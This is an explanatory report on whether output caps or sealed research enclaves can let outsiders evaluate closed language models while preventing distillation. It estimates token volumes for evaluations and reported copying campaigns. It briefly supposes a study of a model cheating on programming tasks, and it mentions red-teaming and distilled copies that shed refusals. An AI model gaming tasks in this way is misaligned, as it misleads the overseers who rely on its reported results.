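# Research output volumes and distillation: can a cap on model outputs allow one and block the other?

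## Distillation, output caps and research enclaves

The companies that build the most capable language models mostly keep them closed. Outsiders can send text to such a model and get text back, usually through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests), but they cannot download its weights, the numbers produced by training that they would need to run the model themselves. Outside researchers still study these models, and nearly every way of doing so requires the model to generate a lot of text. That text can also be used to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation works regardless of why the outputs were collected.

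Suppose an outside team wants to know how often a closed model cheats on long programming tasks. It plans 100 tasks, with five versions of the instructions and ten attempts at each version. Even ten attempts may well miss a behavior that occurs once in twenty, and fewer would be more likely to miss it. The plan requires 5,000 rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by an AI agent at a task, usually over many steps. The team would use the rollouts to study cheating, but the developer's security staff would also be right to see them as 5,000 worked examples of a strong agent doing difficult work, which is roughly what a competitor would request.

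Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assessed this risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British security think tank. They rated an evaluator's ability to query a model as a medium risk for model theft, a category in which they include distillation. Medium means that the access meaningfully helps the thief but isn't the main mechanism. The ratings are not firm, since they come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, the researchers call them indicative, and Google supported the project. The researchers propose several controls, including a contractual ban on "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. They also want evaluators to have policies for storing and retaining transcripts, so they evidently expect evaluators to keep some. But a transcript kept for analysis is hard to distinguish from one kept for training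 until somebody trains on it.

Refusing the team outright also has a drawback. As Hurel and colleagues note, signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code does not define sufficient access.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone copying the model can use the chosen tokens alone or, with better access, the probabilities.

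The simpler method is to train the student on the text the teacher writes. The copier collects prompts and the teacher's responses, then trains the student to predict those responses token by token. Training lowers −log q(x), where x is the token the teacher wrote and q(x) is the probability the student gave it. This method doesn't use the teacher's internals. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, gives the example of DeepSeek, which used ordinary fine-tuning to train compact Qwen and Llama models on reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its final answer) from its R1 model.

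With the probabilities, the student can instead lower −Σ p(v) log q(v), a sum over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for v. A written token is a single draw from p, so the loss on text equals this sum on average but is noisier. For example, if the teacher gives "Paris" 82% and "the" 6% as the next token, the text might contain only "Paris". Estimating the 6% to within about one percentage point from text would take some 560 repeats of the same prompt (0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 0.01²), whereas the probabilities include it exactly. The practical gap is smaller because students generalize from one prompt to the next, but probabilities still provide more information per token.

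They also permit on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher only scores each of the student's tokens, so a meter that counts only what the teacher writes would read zero. The Hugging Face article contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the model gets one number for a whole attempt. It cites the report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which on-policy distillation took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

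Ordinary customers cannot do this with a closed model. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, notes that APIs do not expose the information it requires, and that distillation today usually means training on another model's text. Such text is evidently valuable, since in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with its Claude models for this purpose. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden distillation for competitive purposes, but that rule depends on what the customer intends, and a provider watching its traffic sees only what the customer sends and how much comes back.

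### Three counts of the same work

"How much" has at least three meanings here, and they can differ by a factor of hundreds.

Processed tokens are everything a model reads and writes in a run, including context it rereads at every step. Generated tokens are only what the model writes, including reasoning that the user may never see. Exported tokens are the model-written text that the researcher can take away.

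An agent run of 20 steps shows how much the first two differ. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a tool executes it, the result is added to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation before writing the next command. Suppose the instructions and the task take 5,000 tokens, the model writes 500 tokens at each step, and each tool result adds 1,500. The conversation then grows by 2,000 tokens a step.

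| Step | Tokens read at this step | Tokens written at this step | Processed so far | Generated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 | 500 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 500 | 13,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 500 | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 500 | 145,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 500 | 490,000 | 10,000 |

By the end the model has processed 490,000 tokens and generated 10,000, a ratio of 49 to 1. The ratio depends on the length of the run, because re-reading grows with the square of the number of steps while writing grows linearly. Doubling the run to 40 steps gives 1.78 million processed tokens and 20,000 generated, or 89 to 1. When a paper reports that an evaluation "used" half a billion tokens, readers therefore need to find out how many of them the model generated. The re-reading is useless for distillation, because a student model learns nothing from repeated copies of the same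 instructions.

The exported count is smaller again, because much of what a reasoning model writes stays with the provider.

### Why customers pay for text they cannot read

Current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The sample response in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* contains 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but receives only the 162 that aren't reasoning. Reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. If a response reaches its length limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer may pay and receive no visible text.

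Providers charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate because the model generates them one at a time, like any other output tokens, and they occupy the same hardware. Whether to show them to the customer is a separate decision. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent documentation for Claude, describes two options, a summary of the reasoning written by a different model or an empty field. No setting returns the raw text. The response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer cannot read but sends back so that the model can continue its reasoning after a tool call.

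Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarizing its models' reasoning, and some of its newer models may refuse requests to spell out their internal reasoning in the visible answer. Interconnects says fear of distillation is "likely" why Google went from showing Gemini's reasoning traces to hiding them. That is an outsider's inference, but it is plausible because DeepSeek used traces to train its smaller models.

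Back in the 20-step run, suppose that 400 of the 500 tokens at each step are hidden reasoning and that the researcher has turned summaries off. The exported count is then 20 × 100 = 2,000 tokens. For the team with 5,000 such rollouts, the totals come to 2.45 billion tokens processed, 50 million generated and 10 million exported. (The figures assume that the model re-reads its own reasoning during the run, which fits how both companies tell developers to handle tool calls. If it did not, the processed count per run would fall from 490,000 to 414,000.)

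Hiding a model's reasoning also hinders researchers, because a team looking for cheating would want to read what the model wrote before it cheated. Hurel and colleagues classify access to the raw reasoning, and to the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, as "grey-box" access, one level above ordinary querying and one below full access to the weights.

### What a cap limits

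A cap is a fixed limit on how much output one user or project may obtain in a given period. It can be set in requests, tokens or dollars, and can apply per day or over the life of a project.

Requests are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of how much text a model returns. One request may return a single letter answering a multiple-choice question, or tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and code. A single request for a long essay could export more than the 20-step run, which exports 2,000 tokens over 20 requests.

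A token cap must specify which tokens it counts. A cap on processed tokens most restricts long agent runs, which re-read the most text, and barely restricts someone who collects long answers to short questions, which is the more efficient way to build a training set. A cap on generated tokens is fairer, but the researcher's total then includes reasoning that only the provider can see.

A dollar cap combines input, output and cached input in a single figure, though each has a different price. Providers charge less for input than for output, and even less for cached input, which is context the system has recently read and stored. Take illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. Without caching, the 20-step run costs $2.65 (480,000 tokens read and 10,000 written). If the cache covers everything the model has already seen,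 437,000 of the tokens read are billed at the cached price and the run costs about $0.68. The text is the same in both cases, so a team whose software makes good use of caching can get nearly four times as much of it for the same budget.

The period a cap covers matters because training data can be collected over time. A daily cap slows someone who is willing to wait for enough outputs to copy a model, but doesn't stop them. It can also obstruct a researcher with a deadline, who may need a month's output in one weekend. A cap on the whole project's output prevents copying by waiting, provided that the same person cannot open a second project.

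All of these differ from the limit that developers set in their own code. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers set a maximum length for each response, including reasoning. That setting protects the customer's budget but doesn't limit the number of responses.

### What an enclave is

A cap limits how much of a model's text researchers can take away, whereas a research enclave restricts what can leave at all. An enclave is a locked computing environment in which outsiders can work on a model without being able to take its weights. With an ordinary API, the researcher's program runs on the researcher's own machine and receives the model's text there. In an enclave, the program runs beside the model, and only what the rules allow can leave.

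The strictest kind relies on hardware. The forum post *Auditor in a box* describes a trusted execution environment as an isolated region of a processor, with a check on which program is loaded. Neither the host machine's operating system nor the infrastructure provider can read the region's memory. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on the technique with Anthropic, identifies three parties with something to protect: the model's owner, the user with sensitive data, and the cloud company that hosts the computation and wants to assure the other two that it cannot see the model or the data.

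Google DeepMind has tried this on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a test in which outside bodies ran confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash-Lite model inside a sealed environment on Google's cloud. They write that, until then, either the evaluators had to hand over their questions or the company had to hand over its weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the test worked. Each party submitted its code and confidential material, and OpenMined's software managed the approvals and ran the job on enclave hardware. The evaluators, AVERI (an auditing institute) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the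 UK's AI safety institute in 2024 used GPT-2 and a public biology dataset, so there were no real secrets to protect. The Google DeepMind pilot ran sets of prompts on a light model, which is less demanding than 5,000 long agent runs on a flagship model.

Under the pilot's arrangement, the developer cannot see the model's responses, so it cannot notice if somebody is harvesting them for distillation. Protecting the outputs is a separate task from protecting the weights, and it depends on what may leave the enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design with controls on exported data, in which the auditor leaves with only the results of a computation that both sides agreed on. Review of those results by people or software before release is usually called output checking.

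Very little data can leave the enclave. If the cheating study releases only a yes or no for each rollout, the model still generates 50 million tokens, but the team exports none of them. Inside the enclave, the team may see more than any API customer. Its program runs next to the model, so it can read the raw reasoning before it is summarized, if the developer permits that. The program may also record activations, the internal numbers a model computes for each token. Activations are not text, so none of the three counts includes them.

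### Four kinds of research

How much output must leave the enclave depends on the research. Evaluations score how well or how safely a model performs set tasks. Red-teamers search for inputs that make the model misbehave or that get past its safeguards. People who collect preference data need pairs or sets of responses with a judgment of which is better, often to train another model, so the text itself is their product. Interpretability researchers study activations to work out how a model produces its outputs.

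A cap can allow this work and block copying only if honest projects use less text than it takes to train a useful student model. That amount depends on the student and the skill, so there may be no single cap high enough for all four activities and low enough to prevent every worthwhile copy. If there isn't, the choice is between a separate budget for each declared purpose and an enclave where the model can write as much as the research requires but most of the text stays inside.

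## How much output it takes to distill a model

Researchers have taught a model competition mathematics with about 1,000 worked answers from a teacher model, while the largest copying campaign that Anthropic has reported involved more than 151 million exchanges. How much teacher output is enough to teach a skill depends on the skill and on the student model, so there is no single threshold on which to base a cap. The published cases fall into three rough sizes: about ten million tokens for a narrow skill, about ten billion for general reasoning, and twenty billion or more for the broad training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

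Most of these cases are measured in examples, so the token totals assume 10,000 generated tokens per reasoning trace. That is the low end of a guess that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made about a different set of outputs. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two for any one dataset, and traces for short math problems are probably shorter. An error of that size could erase the gap between general reasoning and broad training, but not the one between the narrow skill and the rest.

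### Competition mathematics from a thousand traces

The smallest cases date from early 2025. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, and paired each with a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini. They used these to fine-tune (further train) Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The fine-tuned model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and 57% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. That gain is only two questions, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, but the model also beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on competition math. At 10,000 tokens a trace, the training set comes to 10 million tokens.

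*LIMO* (2025) reports a similar result with 817 examples, or about 8 million tokens. The student was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the reasoning came from several models, including DeepSeek-R1. After training, the student scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, an easier set of competition problems.

The team with 5,000 rollouts would also take away ten million tokens from its cheating study. That text would not teach the same skill, because it would be mostly commands and short remarks with the reasoning removed.

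*LIMO* argues that so little text can be enough because the student already knew the mathematics from its original training, and the examples only showed it how to use that knowledge in a long chain of reasoning. Later evidence partly supports this. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) notes that Muennighoff and colleagues gained little when they trained on their full pool of 59,000 examples instead of the best 1,000. It also cites work in which students with three billion weights or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces and did better on shorter ones. That result is consistent with small models having less knowledge for the examples to draw out.

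A thousand traces also copied only one ability of a 2025 model. *Z1* (2025) includes in its comparison a student model with seven billion weights that learned from 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. The student scored 79.2% on a standard set of math problems but 4.7% on a hard coding benchmark. A Qwen model of the same size, built for coding, scored 20.3% on that benchmark without any reasoning traces. Even in math, 57% on AIME is far below the best models of 2026.

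### General reasoning from a million traces

DeepSeek trained compact models on R1's traces, using about 800,000 examples, or about 8 billion tokens on the same assumption. The seven-billion-parameter version, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 51% on AIME 2024 and 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

An open project then did better with a similar amount of text. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such a dataset. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples (about 12 billion tokens) in math, code and science. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the student. The student scored 69% on AIME 2024 and 54% on GPQA Diamond. Across 12 benchmarks, it averaged 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's student of the same size.

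The project's successive releases show scores rising with the amount of data:

| Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

Volume can't explain all of the improvement, because the questions and the teacher changed too. Between the last two releases, the dataset grew by only a fifth, yet the score on AIME 2025 rose by almost 15 points. Guha and colleagues still credit scale with significant gains, which fits poorly with the plateau that Muennighoff and colleagues saw at 59,000 examples. A likely reason is that Guha's student model was smaller and had more left to learn, and that the project targeted code and science as well as math.

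Two of their findings bear on research transcripts. Taking many answers to the same question from the teacher was an effective way to enlarge a dataset, by at least 16 times. At that rate, 1.2 million answers would need only 75,000 questions (1,200,000 ÷ 16). They also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none improved the student significantly. When researchers repeat each task ten times to get reliable statistics, the nine extra runs are therefore still useful to a copier, who might not even need to separate the successes from the failures.

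### Broad post-training from twenty billion tokens

A usable assistant has to do more than reason about exam questions. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, write code, use tools and hold a conversation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that developers can use a teacher model's outputs in either phase (CNAS, 2026). Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on examples of good responses.

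Lambert helped build Olmo 3, a language model with published training data. He puts its SFT dataset at 20 billion tokens and writes that a developer could build such a dataset from a stronger model's outputs. He considers ten times as much "very reasonable". In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that SFT datasets usually contain on the order of a million prompts. If Olmo 3's dataset had about a million, each response would average about 20,000 tokens.

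| Dataset | Student | Teacher | Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini | 1,000 | 10,000 (assumed) | 10 million | 57% on AIME 2024 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Several, including DeepSeek-R1 | 817 | 10,000 (assumed) | 8 million | 57.1% on AIME 2024 |
| R1 distillation | Qwen, 7 billion weights | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 10,000 (assumed) | 8 billion | 51% on AIME 2024 |
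| OpenThoughts 3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 10,000 (assumed) | 12 billion | 69% on AIME 2024 |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | Olmo 3 | Several | About 1 million (assumed) | 20,000 (implied) | 20 billion | A starting point for further training |

The last row has no score because the SFT set is only one stage of the recipe. Twenty billion tokens can be enough to start the process but not to finish it. Lambert describes a long process in which the developer goes on to generate and filter more data and then runs extensive reinforcement learning.

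### How much the copying campaigns collected

The datasets above are public, but the figures for covert copying come from the companies that say it happened to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It says the three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought agent skills such as coding and tool use, while DeepSeek's requests included general reasoning and grading other answers.

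Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so Lambert estimated the number of tokens in Interconnects by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per response. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million exchanges, which would be 164 to 410 billion tokens. He rounds this to 150 to 400 billion. The tokens-per-response figure is a guess, and he writes that estimates will vary.

Lambert's estimate may be far too high for agent work, because each step is a separate exchange and the model in the 20-step run wrote only 500 tokens per step. If the campaigns consisted of runs like that, the 16.4 million exchanges would contain 8.2 billion generated tokens, which is 1/50 to 1/20 of Lambert's estimate.

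| Laboratory and date of Anthropic's report | Exchanges | At 500 tokens each | At 10,000 each | At 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | 150,000 | 75 million | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot, February 2026 | 3.4 million | 1.7 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February 2026 | 13 million | 6.5 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba, September 2026 | 151 million | 75.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

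Even on the lowest assumption, MiniMax collected nearly as much text as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax collected several times as much text as the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set contains.

The Alibaba row comes from a second disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw this traffic between May and July, peaking at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's count had also grown, to more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July. That is about 80 times the February figure. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發*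 (2026) adds more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot from May to July and over 400,000 for the electronics company Xiaomi. It also reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, so a company can obtain a model's outputs without querying the model itself.

These are one company's attributions. OpenAI published a much smaller count in September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from more than 4,000 users over two days in July. The requests did not necessarily succeed. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was the product of distillation.

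### Why there is no fixed threshold

A copier who gets a tenth of the text still gets much more than a tenth of the benefit. Researchers describe this with distillation scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of many training runs. In simplified form, the student's error is E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of teacher text, E is the error that more text cannot remove for that student and teacher, and B and β come from the fit. If β were 0.3, an illustrative value, ten times as much text would halve the part of the error that text can remove. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens would remove half of the removable error present at 10 million, the next 900 million tokens would remove a quarter, and the next 9 billion would remove an eighth.

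The comparison in *Z1* shows a similar pattern. Of two students with 32 billion weights, one trained on 17,000 traces scored 88.6% on the math problems and one trained on 800,000 scored 94.3%. The second had 47 times the data but scored less than six points higher, though the teachers differed and scores near 100% have little room to rise. A cap that limits a copier to a fraction of the ideal dataset may therefore still let it get most of the value of distillation.

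The base model matters even more. A model with 32 billion weights reached 57% on AIME 2024 after training on a thousand traces, whereas a model with seven billion weights reached 51% after training on 800,000. The test conditions weren't identical, but that can't explain such a large contrast. If the account in *LIMO* is right and the examples mainly draw out what a model already knows, fewer examples should be needed as freely available base models improve. A cap based on the student models of 2025 would already be out of date.

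The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better students with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on their target benchmarks. Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have both had great trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected smaller model. Sometimes a new teacher's text makes the student worse. So a token from a frontier model isn't automatically more useful for training than a token from an open one, and a copier facing a strict cap on a closed model may use an open model instead, unless they want skills that only the closed model has.

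Good prompts are scarce as well. Lambert says finding them is often the hardest part of building an SFT dataset today, especially prompts that come with an environment in which the student can later practice. Anthropic observed the same need in its February cases, where some distillers wanted Claude's responses and others wanted it to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic later alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its responses, which would give them real prompts with no extra effort. Research transcripts also include prompts, many of them designed by experts, so the transcripts are probably more useful to a copier than one would estimate from their token count alone.

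At the frontier, the student also needs reinforcement learning after training on the teacher's text. It has to make its own attempts at tasks, and another model's attempts can't replace them. According to Lambert, generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise ties the student's abilities partly to the number of outputs and partly to the computing power available to train it. A laboratory with plenty of text and few chips would be able to complete the SFT stage but not the reinforcement learning that follows.

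### Does distillation still matter?

Lambert doubts that distillation explains much of what Chinese laboratories have achieved. He wrote in February that 150,000 samples were "only scratching the surface" in training a language model. DeepSeek's use of Claude looked to him like a small team's experiment, and he expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next flagship model. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax volumes could meaningfully improve post-training, but he still did not consider distillation a crucial factor.

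By the time of his later post, he thought distillation was losing importance. Good examples from a teacher model mattered a lot when fine-tuning on examples supplied most of a model's improvement after pre-training, but developers now get more of that improvement from reinforcement learning. Open models have also become good enough to serve as teachers. He adds that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two leading Chinese models, came out too soon to have been trained on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5.

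He is probably right about DeepSeek's flagship, but whether 150,000 exchanges are "negligible" depends on the model being trained. The OpenThoughts project used fewer examples, 114,000, to bring a small model to 29% on AIME 2024, about double the score its predecessor reached with 17,000 examples. The usefulness of the exchanges also depends on how many contained full answers, since a grading request may return little more than a score.

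Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum worry more about what a copied model could do than about who is ahead. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add further checks, but someone who trains a student model on the original's helpful answers can pass on its skills without the refusals. Anthropic gives biological weapons and cyberattacks as examples, and warns that the damage multiplies if the copier publishes the student's weights.

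Anthropic also claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its February post doesn't demonstrate this, because it counts exchanges but doesn't measure a student model before and after training. The most telling evidence in the post is that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest outputs were worth having, but the post doesn't show how much they helped.

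Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Lambert builds open models using text from other models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell what they say others are stealing. Their positions are more compatible than they sound, because a laboratory could gain little overall from distillation and still acquire one dangerous skill. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model enters a new domain in which the teacher is far ahead, and his example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories lead. Developers would also worry most about a copy in a domain like that. Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that small, well-trained models often outperform larger general ones in the field they were trained for. A narrow copy could therefore be dangerous at volumes that Lambert would call trivial, at least if cyber skills can be distilled from as little output as competition math,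 which nobody has shown publicly.

### OpenAI's test of exact reasoning traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an internal study of how cyber skills pass from a teacher model to a student. The company suspected that ordinary coding and defensive security work could teach a student skills that are also useful to an attacker, and it wanted to know how much the teacher's hidden reasoning adds to this transfer.

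OpenAI started every training run from the same pre-trained student. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI first fine-tuned the students and then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, its advantage narrowed. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that this student then led only at the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student won when both had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favorably to the traces, as an advantage that persisted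 at higher inference budgets (the computing a model may use while it answers). The exact traces may have taught a long style of reasoning that helps only when the model has enough computing to use it, but this is speculation.

The result fits Lambert's view that reinforcement learning dilutes what a student gets from its teacher. It fits less well with another claim in his later post, that a teacher's outputs would be "very hard to train on" without the reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's study, a student with only summaries of the reasoning did better at the lower budgets.

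Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures the value of the exact traces, not of distillation as a whole. This limits what OpenAI can conclude about hiding the traces. OpenAI still takes the results to suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, and they do suggest this for a copier with the largest computing budgets. A copier with less computing power would have lost nothing by working from the visible text, which is the same text that researchers export.

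## How much output evaluations generate

Anyone planning an evaluation can estimate its output beforehand by multiplying four numbers:

generated tokens = tasks × repeats × configurations × tokens per attempt

A repeat is another attempt at the same task under the same conditions. A configuration is one combination of model settings, instructions and scaffold. The scaffold is the software that runs an agent's tools and controls what the model sees at each step. For the cheating study, the formula gives 100 × 10 × 5 × 10,000, or 50 million tokens. That is an ordinary amount, since models in recent evaluations have written from about 10 million to 144 million tokens per configuration, and researchers rarely test only one.

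### Tokens per attempt

A model can write ten times as much on the same questions if it reasons for longer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ran its whole Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons. It wrote 13.1 million tokens and scored 58 at the lowest setting, compared with 143.7 million tokens and a score of 66 at the highest.

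Gaining those eight points took 11 times as much text. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do, as is usual with dangerous skills, has little choice but to use the setting that generates more text.

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model generated 10.3 million tokens at low effort and 54.3 million at maximum effort, both below the median of 65.4 million for comparable models.

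These figures count generated tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company includes reasoning tokens whether or not the provider returns their text. The exported volume is therefore much smaller. If a fifth of the text were visible, as in the 20-step run, Astra would have exported about 11 million of its 54.3 million generated tokens.

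The gap is widest on exam questions, where a model may reason for pages and then answer in a few words. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running it on Humanity's Last Exam at about $2,200. At $50 per million output tokens, that would buy about 44 million tokens if nearly all of it went on output, while the answers alone would fit in a short booklet.

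Agent tasks raise the count in a different way, because the model writes something at every step and the number of steps can be very large. In one part of the current index, AA-Briefcase, an agent works on a business project for up to 500 turns. If the 20-step run continued in the same pattern for 500 steps, the model would write 250,000 tokens and process about 252 million, roughly a thousand times as many. (By the end its conversation would also slightly exceed a million tokens, which is all that Fable 5.1 or Astra can hold, so a real agent would have to shorten its history along the way.)

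In this pattern, a budget of 100 million processed tokens per attempt would run out after about 314 steps, by which point the model would have written only 157,000 tokens. Ten such attempts would process a billion tokens and generate about 1.6 million.

### Repeats, configurations and tasks

Evaluators repeat tasks because a model may solve a problem once and fail the next time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the index uses one to five repeats, with more on some of the smaller test sets.

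| Part of the index | Tasks | Repeats | Attempts | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | 91 | Finished business documents |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 657 | Actions in simulated office software |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 500 | Answers about long documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 396 | Changes to open-source code |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 198 | Commands on a computer |
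| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 210 | Commands for scientific work |
| CritPt v2 | 40 | 5 | 200 | Physics solutions as code, formulas or numbers |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | Answers to factual questions |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Answers to exam questions |
| Total | 5,156 | | 6,252 | |

If Astra's 54.3 million tokens come from this version of the index, Astra averaged about 8,700 tokens per attempt at maximum effort, close to the 10,000 in the cheating study. The length of attempts varies widely. Nearly two thirds of them are single questions from the last two sets, and the 1,552 agent attempts probably account for much more than their share of the text.

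The number of configurations grows when researchers test what makes a model behave differently. Testing Astra at all five of its effort settings takes 140.7 million tokens instead of 54.3 million. Researchers may also need to test several scaffolds, since the same model can do well in one and badly in another. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the public results of 101 agents, built on 23 scaffolds, for Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version with 89 tasks. At five attempts per task, that is almost 45,000 attempts at one small benchmark.

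Tasks are easy to add if a program can write them. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built more than 30,000 questions about the future of research, such as which of four papers would collect the most citations. They tested models without tools, as agents, and as agents with extra instructions. They also limited agents to 15, 30 or 50 messages with their tools before answering. They compared five combinations of these settings. Running every question in all five would take more than 150,000 attempts per model.

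An evaluation can also generate output from models other than the one under study. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the results. A cap on one company's outputs can therefore obstruct an evaluation of another company's model if the evaluator uses the first company's model as a judge.

### Measured volumes

In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that order food and book travel can be led into unsafe actions. They built 750 tasks and ran about 1,000 attempts per agent, averaging 20 turns each. The extra attempts are probably re-runs, since the team repeated a third of the tasks with a different model playing the customer. They estimate that each agent read 100 million tokens and wrote 50 million, or about 50,000 written tokens per attempt. Together, the seven agents wrote an estimated 350 million tokens.

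These are round estimates, and they don't always match the costs that Zheng and colleagues list. They put GPT-4.1 at $400, but 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens would cost $875 at their stated prices. If the input estimate is right, $400 would cover only 16 million output tokens. The 50 million is therefore better read as an upper-end figure for a model that reasons at length than as a measurement of each agent.

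Artificial Analysis relies mainly on the counts that providers report, so its figures are more reliable. It says Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 at maximum effort, which puts Fable 5 at roughly 85 million (143.7 million ÷ 1.7). The volume also depends on the edition of the index. A later listing, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives 110 million tokens and a score of 50, down from 66, so the tests had evidently changed.

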